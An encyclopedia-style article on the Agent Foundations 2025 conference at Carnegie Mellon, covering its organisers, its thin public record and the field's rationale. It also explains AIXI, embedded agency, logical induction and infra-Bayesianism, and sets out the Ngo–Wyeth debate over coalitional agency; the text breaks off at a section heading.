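# The Agent Foundations 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon University

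## The conference: dates, organisers, participants and surviving record

Agent Foundations 2025 was a research conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its organisers scheduled it for March 3–7, 2025, and planned for 30 to 40 people. The subject was the mathematics of agency, belief and decision, which most people in this small field study because they hope it will help make advanced AI safe. The small public record consists of a one-page call for applications, the comments underneath it, a similar call for the following year, and some writing by a participant, Cole Wyeth, about arguments that began at the conference.

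In this literature, an agent is anything that has some picture of its situation and acts to bring about outcomes it favours, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a company. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research into what agents are and how they reason, choose and stay aligned with others' aims. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, originally used the name for their own agenda, which relied heavily on logic and decision theory.

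The standard model of an agent has two parts, belief and utility. Belief comes in degrees. A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the agent is in a claim, so it makes sense even for things that happen only once. The probabilities an agent assigns before it sees the evidence in question are its prior. When evidence E arrives, the agent updates its confidence in a hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

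P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. An expected-utility maximiser has one fixed utility function and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent's prior gives each possibility one half. The chance of heads on the first toss is then 3/4. Someone offers a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $4 on tails. If utility is just dollars, the bet is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 4 = −0.25, so the agent declines. After the agent sees one toss land heads, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the coin is fair from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the chance of heads on the next toss to 5/6. The same bet is now worth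 5/6 − 4/6, or about +0.17, so the agent accepts, even though its utilities haven't changed.

Real problems have far more than two hypotheses, and no physical agent can do all the calculations. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the ideal model, then has a chapter on bounded rationality, which covers ways to avoid or reduce the computation required.

### The call for applications

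The details of the conference come from *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, a short post by Gietelink Oldenziel and "windows" (2025) on LessWrong. Much of this field's informal writing appears on that discussion site. Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher who had announced a larger theory conference the summer before, published the post on January 19, 2025. The second author is known only by a username, and the post is also listed on that user's LessWrong profile.

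Applicants had one week to apply, until January 26. Papers were due on February 17, two weeks before the opening day. The organisers promised talks, breakout sessions and "other activities", and listed seventeen possible topics, from bounded decision-making to trade between agents that never interact. Attendance was free and included lunch, dinner and snacks every day, but the organisers did not fund travel or lodging. That probably favoured people who lived nearby or had an employer willing to pay, though no attendance figures exist to check this.

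Replies in the comments said that the form should have an option for submitting talks and that paper submissions were not exclusive, so authors could send the same work elsewhere. The organisers used in-jokes, inviting readers to "endlessly debate your favored decision theory" and to "precommit to precommit".

### Who took part

All of that shows only that the conference was planned. The evidence that it took place, and of who attended, comes from later writing by participants, in practice Wyeth and the people who replied to Wyeth.

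Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, wrote one piece in reply to remarks at the conference by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, about whether a capable agent is a coalition of smaller ones. Ngo had asked for the reply and then responded to it in writing, so that part of the record comes from two people. In a second piece, on whether an agent should stay bound by its earlier beliefs, Wyeth credited conversations with many people at the conference, including the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Garrabrant and Demski did much of MIRI's best-known work on agents that have to reason about a world they are part of.

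Mohseni is the one with a documented tie to the host university. Wyeth misspells the surname, but the other details match an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Philosophy who works on metascience and AI safety. In an interview Carnegie Mellon published to introduce new faculty, Mohseni says that present AI models do not look much like the rational agents of decision theory, since their "beliefs" and "values" are often incoherent. If later systems come closer, Mohseni asks which theory of rational action they will converge on and which they should. These questions are very close to the subject of the conference. However, the interview does not mention the event, and it would be a guess to infer from Mohseni's participation that the philosophy department hosted it.

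That makes six names, against a planned attendance of 30 to 40. All six come from Wyeth's writing, so they reflect whom Wyeth argued with that week and are a poor guide to the whole group.

### What is missing

The public record contains no programme, no talk titles, no attendee list, no recordings and no set of accepted papers. Nor does it settle what Carnegie Mellon contributed beyond the location. (The university's April 2025 workshop on language-model agents was a separate event.)

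There were some signs of this gap before the conference. A reader who could not attend asked in the comments on *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* whether anyone would record the sessions, and got no answer. The call linked to a conference website, but one commenter found that the link led back to the post, and another reported it still broken before someone got it to open. The rule on papers may also have contributed. An author who was free to publish elsewhere had no particular reason to label the result as a conference paper, so work presented in Pittsburgh could now be in circulation with nothing to connect it to the event.

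Small workshops often leave a record this sparse, but it limits what anyone can claim about the conference. Two arguments can be traced to the conference because a participant wrote them up. It is not known whether they were the main topics of the week or came up in side conversations.

### The series and its larger relative

The 2025 conference was probably the second in the Agent Foundations series. A commenter under the call for it was looking forward to the event because "the 2023 conference was great". On December 5, 2025, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, the call for the next meeting, described that meeting as the third in the series. Counting the 2025 conference as the second assumes that the 2023 event was the first and that none took place in 2024. No source states this outright.

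The 2025 call names no organisation, only "we". The 2026 call carries the name of Iliad, a nonprofit for foundational alignment research that runs courses, a fellowship and a range of conferences. Two of the four people who wrote the 2026 call, Gietelink Oldenziel and "windows", also wrote the 2025 one. This is good evidence that the same circle ran both meetings, but weak evidence that Iliad, as a body, ran the earlier one.

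The plan for 2026 was almost the same, with about 35 attendees meeting at Carnegie Mellon for five days, March 2–6. Iliad cut the seventeen topics to six broad ones, including decision theory, causality and learning theory. A local student who wrote in, doubting they had anything to contribute, was told to apply anyway. There is no record of whether the meeting took place. Udell, the call's lead author, later posted on LessWrong to advertise a month-long course, a fellowship and a summer conference, but did not post a report on the Pittsburgh meeting there.

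That summer conference is part of ILIAD, a larger series of events with some of the same people behind it. In June 2024, Gietelink Oldenziel posted *Announcing ILIAD*, a call for more than 100 researchers to meet at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Agent foundations was one of several topics, along with singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn). The announcement listed eleven confirmed speakers, including Garrabrant, and offered financial support to those who needed it. Part of the programme was an unconference, where participants propose and lead their own sessions. *Announcing ILIADIII*, the call for August 2026, raised the target to 150 to 200 people and again offered help with travel and lodging.

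The Carnegie Mellon meeting was about a third the size of an ILIAD conference, kept to one subfield, and paid for less. The biggest difference was in what was made public. Gietelink Oldenziel announced ILIAD's 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, within a month of the Carnegie Mellon meeting. ILIAD put the ODYSSEY submissions online and links to a volume of proceedings. The same circle could evidently produce a written record, but for the Carnegie Mellon meeting it either did not try to or did not publish one.

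### Why hold such a meeting

None of the organisers published a rationale for the 2025 conference. The nearest thing is a conversation from fourteen months earlier, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, in which Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) assumed the field was worth having and asked how to strengthen it. They used "agent foundations" to mean something wider than MIRI's original agenda.

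Matt MacDermott made the case for the research itself. He argued that most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals people would rather they did not, and that the existing mathematics of agency is not much use for understanding or preventing this. Better mathematics seemed within reach to him, mainly because so few people have looked for it. He flagged this last step as the controversial one, and it is the weak point of the argument. A lack of effort can explain why no one has found a theory yet, but so can the absence of any neat theory to find.

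Gietelink Oldenziel argued that much of science advances through small groups that spend many years building up very specific knowledge, which outsiders can hardly read. From a distance, a group that has solved three parts of a problem but is stuck on the fourth can be hard to distinguish from the many groups that are getting nowhere. (Gietelink Oldenziel's "conservative estimate", given without a source, was that 90–95% of academic science and engineering is irrelevant or otherwise bad.) Since nobody can pick the winners in advance, Gietelink Oldenziel favoured making many highly specific bets, as a venture capitalist would. On this view, the field was not doing so. It drew on a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, and its young recruits spent much of their energy reinventing things that specialists elsewhere already knew.

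All three therefore wanted to attract established academics. MacDermott proposed reversing the usual mentoring programme by sending junior people who know the alignment literature to assist senior researchers in fields such as information theory or complexity science. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that ideas, rather than money, persuade academics, who have to see a problem as interesting, solvable and open to the particular methods they have spent a career learning. Nora Ammann said that finding senior people takes workshops, conferences and personal networks, because they will not come in through open applications. The 2025 meeting did take open applications, with a one-week window. It reached at least one academic philosopher, Mohseni, though he worked on the same campus.

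Ammann also worried that some researchers become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" and lose any connection to the risks that were supposed to motivate the work, and so thought the field needs a steady signal from the practical side. MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether newcomers should start with the problems of alignment and turn to agency only if their expertise led them there.

Some readers of *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* disagreed with it. One wanted more people to study agency for its own sake, arguing that nobody yet knows which concepts are right and that too much emphasis on a few named problems will make everyone think alike. This reader noted that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon all did open-ended work before their theories took shape. Another compared the field to climate science. Climate researchers may well have chosen their subject to reduce the harm from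 warming, but their daily work is to study how the climate behaves, and it would be odd for a journal to reject a paper because it did nothing to cut emissions. Likewise, this reader argued, a theory of how goals work and how stable they are need not include advice on which goals to give a machine.

The conference seems to have leaned towards the readers. Only one of the seventeen topics in *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* contains the word "alignment". The reader who asked about recordings also asked whether the topics would deal exclusively with existential risk, and neither question was answered.

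## Ideal agents and the problems of reasoning from inside the world

The organisers invited work on the seventeen topics listed in *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, but the list doesn't show what was presented. Many of the topics, including embedded agency, logical inductors and ontological crises, concern the same problem. Theorists have a precise account of an ideal agent that acts on its world from outside, but nothing comparable for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, as every real agent is.

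### AIXI, the agent outside the world

The ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives each program q a prior weight that depends only on its length in bits:

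weight of q = 2^(−length of q)

A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one starts out 1,024 times more likely, in keeping with Occam's razor. After each cycle, AIXI discards every program that would have responded to its actions with percepts other than the ones it received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

To plan, AIXI reasons backwards from the end of its lifetime. For every history that could lead up to the last cycle, it finds the final action with the highest expected reward. Given those choices it finds the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. For a lifetime of m cycles, with actions a, percepts e and rewards r, it picks the first action a₁ that maximises

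Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [r₁ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here Σ(e) sums over possible percepts, max(a) takes the best action, and ξ is the total weight of the programs that output those percepts when given those actions.

Suppose only two programs survive and one button press remains. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 20-bit program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 1,000. The expected reward is 1,024/1,025 for left and 1,000/1,025 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the reward of 1,000 were 1,100 instead, AIXI would press right. With more presses to come, AIXI would also take into account what each press reveals, which is why it sometimes explores.

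If the true environment is computable, AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee good results. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads to permanent heaven or permanent hell, and the worlds differ only in which action leads where. No agent can do well in both without knowing which one it is in. Hutter can show only that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

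No computer can run AIXI. Some programs never produce their next output, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the weights in ξ cannot be calculated exactly. A computer can approximate some uncomputable quantities by repeatedly revising an answer that eventually converges on the truth, though nobody can tell when. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI cannot be computed even in this way. One reason is that no such procedure can reliably detect when two actions are exactly tied. The other is that the original definition of long-run reward assumes the agent survives forever. A version that chooses nearly optimal actions and uses a different definition of reward can be computed this way. Hutter's bounded variant, AIXItl, is fully computable, but its running time grows as t × 2^l, where t limits the time and l the length of the programs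 it considers. For a length of 100 bits, 2^l exceeds 10^30.

### What changes for an embedded agent

Most people in this field want to understand agents and have no plan to run AIXI, so its intractability alone would not bother them. They object that it leaves out features that every real agent has. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, can hold every possible game in mind, and never has to think about the brain doing the playing.

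An embedded agent has none of these advantages. It doesn't send actions and receive percepts across a clean boundary, especially if the world contains copies of it. It is smaller than the world, so it can't store a full model of it. It can also reason about and change itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, and those parts might work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these difficulties overlap, so attempts to fix one tend to run into another.

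### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. AIXI would treat the payoff as a function of its action and take the $10. An embedded agent that knows its own code may be able to work out which bill it will take. It then has to ask what would happen if it did something that it knows it won't do. Conditional probability is no help here:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

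If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger failure, caused by logic, in an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent receives whichever bill it takes, so one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

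Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5. That makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can also prove that last sentence. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So there is a proof of P, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and further thought won't help the agent avoid the mistake, because acting on the proof makes it correct.

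The obvious fixes help only partly. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first will take the $10 in this simple world, but in a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the spurious proof can be the shortest. Giving the agent a little uncertainty about its hardware makes the probabilities well defined, but not necessarily sensible. For example, the agent might avoid the right-hand path because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits.

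Occasionally forcing the agent to try each action at random gives it real data, but the data can mislead. For example, someone applying for a job as a security guard might face an interviewer who can read their character. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but a settled disposition to steal would keep them from getting the job. Random trials would teach the applicant what happens after an unpredictable theft, but not what happens if they are disposed to steal.

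Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that nobody can yet write down what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that is part of the calculation, even when the right answer is obvious. They are not predicting that advanced machines will pick up the wrong bill. The call listed this problem as "logical counterfactuals", and much of the work on decision theories starts from it.

### Uncertainty about logic

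Unlike real reasoners, AIXI also knows every consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Someone who knows how to compute π may still not know whether that digit is a 7, and can find out by thinking, without observing anything new. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because a claim can never be less probable than another claim that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

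*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner posts prices while a slow process produces proofs. Traders buy and sell at those prices, using strategies computable in time polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, judged by the truth values that the proofs so far still allow. The logical induction criterion is that no trader using such a strategy exploits the market.

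This condition implies that every price must settle down. If the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat, gaining 20 cents each time and never risking more than a single share. The condition rules that out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends the argument to any pattern in logic that a fast algorithm could find. If the prices never came to reflect the pattern, some trader could make money from it indefinitely. If no fast method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

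Garrabrant and colleagues also built an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their trades smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a sentence like "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price.

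The logical induction algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and nearly all its guarantees concern the long run. No computable rule can give the time a logical inductor needs to bring its price for each provable sentence within a given distance of $1, because such a rule could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and that is known to be impossible. The algorithm also has no way to decide what to think about. It eventually gives an agent reasonable beliefs about unproved mathematics, but it doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't solve the problem of the $5 and $10 bills.

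### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An embedded agent can't rely on this assumption, because it is too small to hold a complete model of the world.

The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters:

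odds for 0.8 over 0.2 = 4^(heads − tails)

With ten more heads than tails, the agent gives odds of 4^10 = 1,048,576 to 1 in favor of something false. Such a lead is common, since a fair coin tossed 100 times shows a surplus of at least ten, one way or the other, a little over a third of the time. At 55 heads and 45 tails, the record is nearly five million times more likely under a fair coin than under a bias of 0.8, but the agent can't notice this because it never considered a fair coin. More tosses don't fix the problem. The surplus keeps returning to zero and drifting off in both directions, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in two false hypotheses.

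Demski and Garrabrant explain that even without realizability, a Bayesian's predictions are never much worse over time than those of the best hypothesis it considers. This guarantee is of little use when all the hypotheses are bad, and it covers only predictions. The known results about AIXI's actions require realizability.

AIXI considers a very large class of environments, but that class can leave out environments that contain other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the simplest case, a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that programs can generate or at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so the first AIXI's hypotheses don't include this world.

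AIXI also has no hypotheses about where its own actions come from. A month after the Pittsburgh meeting, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examined the most direct fix, "joint AIXI", which predicts its actions and percepts together as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but apparently no one had checked in detail. Wyeth and Hutter used a trivial environment in which each percept copies the action before it. They proved that certain sequences of actions stop joint AIXI from ever settling on this rule.

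The proof is limited because it requires an adversary to pick the actions, and an agent choosing for itself might never produce such a sequence. Joint AIXI's predicted probabilities can also add up to less than one, since some programs stop producing output. When Wyeth and Hutter rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, the agent learned every environment without randomness, even when an adversary picked the actions. They doubt that this extends to random environments and leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well when it picks its own actions.

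Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers devised in 2015. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When either definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. An agent with such an oracle can include others like itself among its hypotheses, which restores realizability. They also point out that a computer can approximate this agent by endlessly revising its output, which isn't possible for plain AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves its own thinking.

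### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesian learning theory, also on the call's list, drops the requirement that an agent's hypotheses include an exact description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it from 2020 onwards. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no assumption about which one is right, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

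One such hypothesis for the coin is that the chance of heads on each toss is between 0.2 and 0.8. This set includes the fair coin, so a run of heads doesn't force the agent into false certainty about a particular bias. The drawback is that the agent becomes cautious. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads is on sale for 40 cents. The ticket is worth 10 cents more than its price if the coin is fair, but it loses 20 cents on average in the worst case, so the agent refuses it. It refuses the matching ticket on tails for the same reason. Oddly, it would buy the two together, because they cost 80 cents in total and always pay $1.

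It guarantees only the result the agent would get under the worst member of the set. If the set is wide, the agent turns down many good bets, and if it is narrow, the truth may again fall outside it. The mathematics is also much harder than ordinary probability, and it does not by itself make the calculations small enough for a real agent.

### Whether concepts carry over

An agent that can't model the world particle by particle has to use coarser concepts, such as tables and people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed mainly by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Temperature is a standard example, since it summarises what matters about a gas to anyone not tracking individual molecules. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system's concept of a person may be close enough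 to ours for us to state goals in terms of it.

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better model of the world and finds that the things it cared about are not in it, like someone devoted to saving souls who stops believing in souls. Demski and Garrabrant note that people kept their values through large changes in theories of fundamental physics, probably because those values concern high-level things like friends and homes. It is much less clear what happens when the high-level concepts themselves change.

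### Does this kind of work help?

None of this came from experiments on AI systems, and the field's critics see that as its main weakness. Alex Altair, who works in the field, defended the method in *Agent foundations*, a LessWrong post from August 2025 (Altair, 2025). Altair described the field as neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. It studies something real, agents, but does so almost entirely with mathematics and philosophy, and it has not yet settled on the right mathematical objects. Altair found it hard even to think of a relevant experiment, because powerful agents did not exist yet, building one to test would be dangerous, and current models did not show the behaviour in question. Altair thought researchers lacked an understanding of facts they already had. Altair's example was Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without running experiments.

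An anonymous commenter replied to the post, arguing that experiments are how one learns whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. The commenter said that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that did not. The commenter also said that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal theory, and that there is no evidence that agency is another.

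The commenter's best point was that humans and current AI models are partial agents we can already study. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there seems to be little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems, which may be just as messy. How far any of these systems behave like agents is an empirical question, and the commenter thought it might be the most important one.

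Altair answered that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair constantly worried about whether the work's assumptions were realistic, and any finished theory would have to work in practice. After a little over three years, Altair did not have a theory definite enough to test. This fairly answers the charge of indifference to reality, but it means that, for now, only the researcher's own judgement can show that the work is on the wrong track.

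Another commenter, "aysja", listed ideas that came largely from thought, including relativity and information theory, and argued that a few such successes can outweigh many failures. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists later tested them. Two readers also challenged the Turing example, objecting that his 1936 work addressed a problem in pure mathematics and was only later used in building computers. Altair admitted to not being very sure of the history. If the two readers are right, the example still shows that theory can precede practice, but not that theorists can set out to solve a practical problem and succeed.

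Mateusz Bagiński took a middle position, suggesting that agency might resemble computation, or it might resemble complex systems, where theorists can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a follow-up post to *Agent foundations*, also treats the question as unsettled.

Cole Wyeth offered the most concrete evidence in the thread, replying to a reader who had compared the field to string theory and asked for testable predictions. Wyeth had predicted from the theory behind AIXI that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs from context alone, without extra training for the task, and apparently they are. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". The finding concerns prediction, which was already the strongest part of AIXI, and has no bearing on the five-and-ten problem or on how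 an agent should reason about itself. Still, this kind of theory did lead to an experiment, which Altair had found hard to imagine.

The critic had also quoted Richard Ngo's earlier warning against reasoning about intelligence as if it were physics. Ngo said in the comments that his position had changed dramatically. He now thought that sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics, and he endorsed something very close to the view he used to criticise. He was still not persuaded by AIXI, and his case against it was one of the arguments Wyeth took away from the conference in Pittsburgh.

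## Is a capable agent a coalition of smaller agents?

The only account of what Ngo said against AIXI in Pittsburgh is Wyeth's reply, a comment under *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, an earlier post in which Ngo objects to the view that rational belief consists of assigning probabilities to propositions. The comment attributes three claims to Ngo:

- An agent is a group of cooperating subagents, and the usual model of one set of beliefs and one set of goals is wrong.
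- Agents need this structure to be robust in hard domains, where they have to invent new concepts.
- AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

As far as Wyeth knew, Ngo had not put these claims in writing, but he had sketched the general idea in *Coalitional agency*, a post that was online by August 2024. The post starts from ontological crises, in which an agent gives up the concepts its goals are defined in. An agent with completely fixed goals would have to keep reasoning in those concepts anyway. Ngo suggested treating an agent's goals as subagents that have an interest in their own survival and bargain over how the agent's goals should change as it learns.

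### Ngo's essay

On March 21, 2025, two weeks after the conference ended, Ngo published a longer account and warned that some of its ideas were half-formed. He wants a scale-free theory of agency, in which the same principles describe part of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country.

He objects to expected-utility maximisation for two reasons. First, it treats beliefs and goals as separate, but agents express both in the same concepts, so changing the concepts changes both. Second, agents often learn habits by trial and error and act on them before they have any idea why those habits work.

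Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, does better on the first point. It models the brain as a stack of layers, each predicting the layer below. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise it or act to make it true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than revising. Ngo thinks the theory lacks an account of how goals within one agent compete or bargain with each other.

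Coalitional agency is Ngo's attempt to combine the two theories. An agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which consists of smaller subagents. Ngo credits the broad idea to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *Society of Mind*, but adds the claim that familiar institutions could hold such an agent together. Subagents would settle what to believe through a prediction market, much like the traders in logical induction. They would bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, and they would vote on values. Ngo hypothesises, but has not proved, that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement.

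### Dividing ten cakes

Ngo's main example is about Alice and Bob, who want to form a joint agent. Their utilities are linear in cake, so a tenth cake is worth as much to either of them as the first. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under fairly mild assumptions, a joint agent that is itself an expected-utility maximiser has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets x of them, the sum is

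w × x + (1 − w) × (10 − x)

where w is Alice's weight. At w = 0.51 every cake moved to Alice raises the sum, so she gets all ten. At 0.49 Bob gets all ten. At exactly 0.5 every division scores 5, and a tiny bribe could shift all the cakes from one to the other.

Suppose the joint agent maximises the product of the utilities instead, x × (10 − x). Giving everything to one person scores 0, a 7–3 split scores 21, and a 5–5 split scores the maximum, 25. Maximising the product is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem when both sides get nothing if talks fail. It is also a simple case of what Scott Garrabrant calls geometric rationality in a series of LessWrong posts that Ngo names as a significant influence.

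Garrabrant scores a gamble by working out each person's expected utility and then multiplying the results. A coin toss for all ten cakes is worth 5 to Alice and 5 to Bob, so it scores 25, while giving all ten to either of them for certain scores 0. The joint agent therefore prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because a gamble's expected utility is an average and can't exceed the utility of its best outcome.

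The preference breaks one of the four conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected-utility maximisation. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three (completeness, transitivity and continuity) as relatively uncontroversial. The independence axiom requires that mixing the same chance of some option C into both A and B never changes which of them the agent prefers:

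A ⪯ B exactly when pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B

Here ⪯ means "is no better than", and p is the probability of C. Let A give all the cakes to Alice, let B and C both give them all to Bob, and let p be one half. The joint agent is indifferent between A and B, so the axiom requires it to be indifferent between a coin toss over A and C and giving everything to Bob. But the product rule scores the coin toss 25 and giving everything to Bob 0.

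Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Bob may get a job in California; otherwise they will choose between Atlanta, which Alice prefers, and Boston, which Bob prefers. Some illustrative utilities make the pattern visible:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 20 | 40 |
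| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.2 | 35.64 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17 | 34 |

If California were never on offer, they would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they plan on Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob does so well if they get California that it is fair to favour Alice if they don't. If the job falls through, they still move to Atlanta. They won't pay anything to switch to Boston, so nobody can exploit them by offering the switch.

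One reader objected that both could do better if Bob insured Alice against having to live in Boston. Garrabrant answered that the example assumes such compensation isn't practical. The same reader argued that a couple's rule for making decisions is an institution, and that calling it a preference leads people to give up a sound theory of individual rationality for no good reason. This second objection is a serious problem for Ngo, whose proposal depends on applying the reasoning about couples to single minds. Garrabrant applies it to single minds too, but says only that it makes sense for a person to treat their own preferences this way.

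### Where the subagents stop

Wyeth first objected that if every agent consists of agents, the division never ends. Without a stopping point, the definition might also cover things that are not agents, such as a lump of material made of molecules made of atoms. Ngo replied that the division ends at subagents whose domains are too simple to require new concepts. A subagent for picking up a cup plans about a second ahead, and he was willing to call it a utility maximiser of very limited scope, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. This answers the regress objection, but it also means that the coalition is ultimately made up of ordinary utility maximisers.

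Wyeth then gave examples of agents with no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and rates positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published in 2011, learns a range of simple games from scratch. It plans by sampling possible futures, and its predictive model is entirely separate from its reward signal. Both examples refute the claim that all agents are coalitions. They are weaker evidence against the claim about robustness, since neither chess nor a small maze requires an agent to form concepts its designers didn't provide.

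The biological examples were about whether a coalition can become a single agent. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that specialize in floating, stinging or digesting. Wyeth argued that they work together so well that an observer does better to treat the colony as one agent and ignore the parts. On this view, selection turns subagents into components with no independent influence. Ngo had pointed to the cells of an animal as subagents. Wyeth answered that bodies have cells because a very large cell couldn't exchange nutrients and waste fast enough, which has nothing to do with robustness. Another reader later made a related argument against scale-freedom, that evolution treats animals and communities differently because the parts of one animal live or die together, while members of a community can prosper at each other's expense.

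Ngo didn't take up the biology, saying that their intuitions were too far apart to resolve the disagreement in text. He conceded that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents become the same in the limit of optimality, but wrote that coalitions are the better model of anything short of it, including agents well beyond human ability. His example of near-optimality was Stockfish, a chess program that calculates so far ahead that it can ignore the usual principles of good play. He wrote that AIXI would become relevant once agents could plan that precisely in the real world. An agent that can't needs a subagent able to object that a clever plan will probably fail, even if that subagent can't follow the plan in its own terms.

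Wyeth asked whether the view was just that coalitions are a good way to build something that behaves approximately like an agent with beliefs and goals, which Wyeth found plausible. Ngo said no. He thought nobody knows what "approximately" means here, because agents with beliefs and goals, as theorists now define them, can't learn new concepts.

This is their main disagreement. AIXI never needs a new concept because it starts with every computable hypothesis, but a smaller agent can't start with them all. AIXI therefore fails as a model of smaller agents, but that doesn't show that they are coalitions. Ngo has not shown that bargaining subagents would invent concepts any better than a single learner with a good learning algorithm.

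### Would the coalition last?

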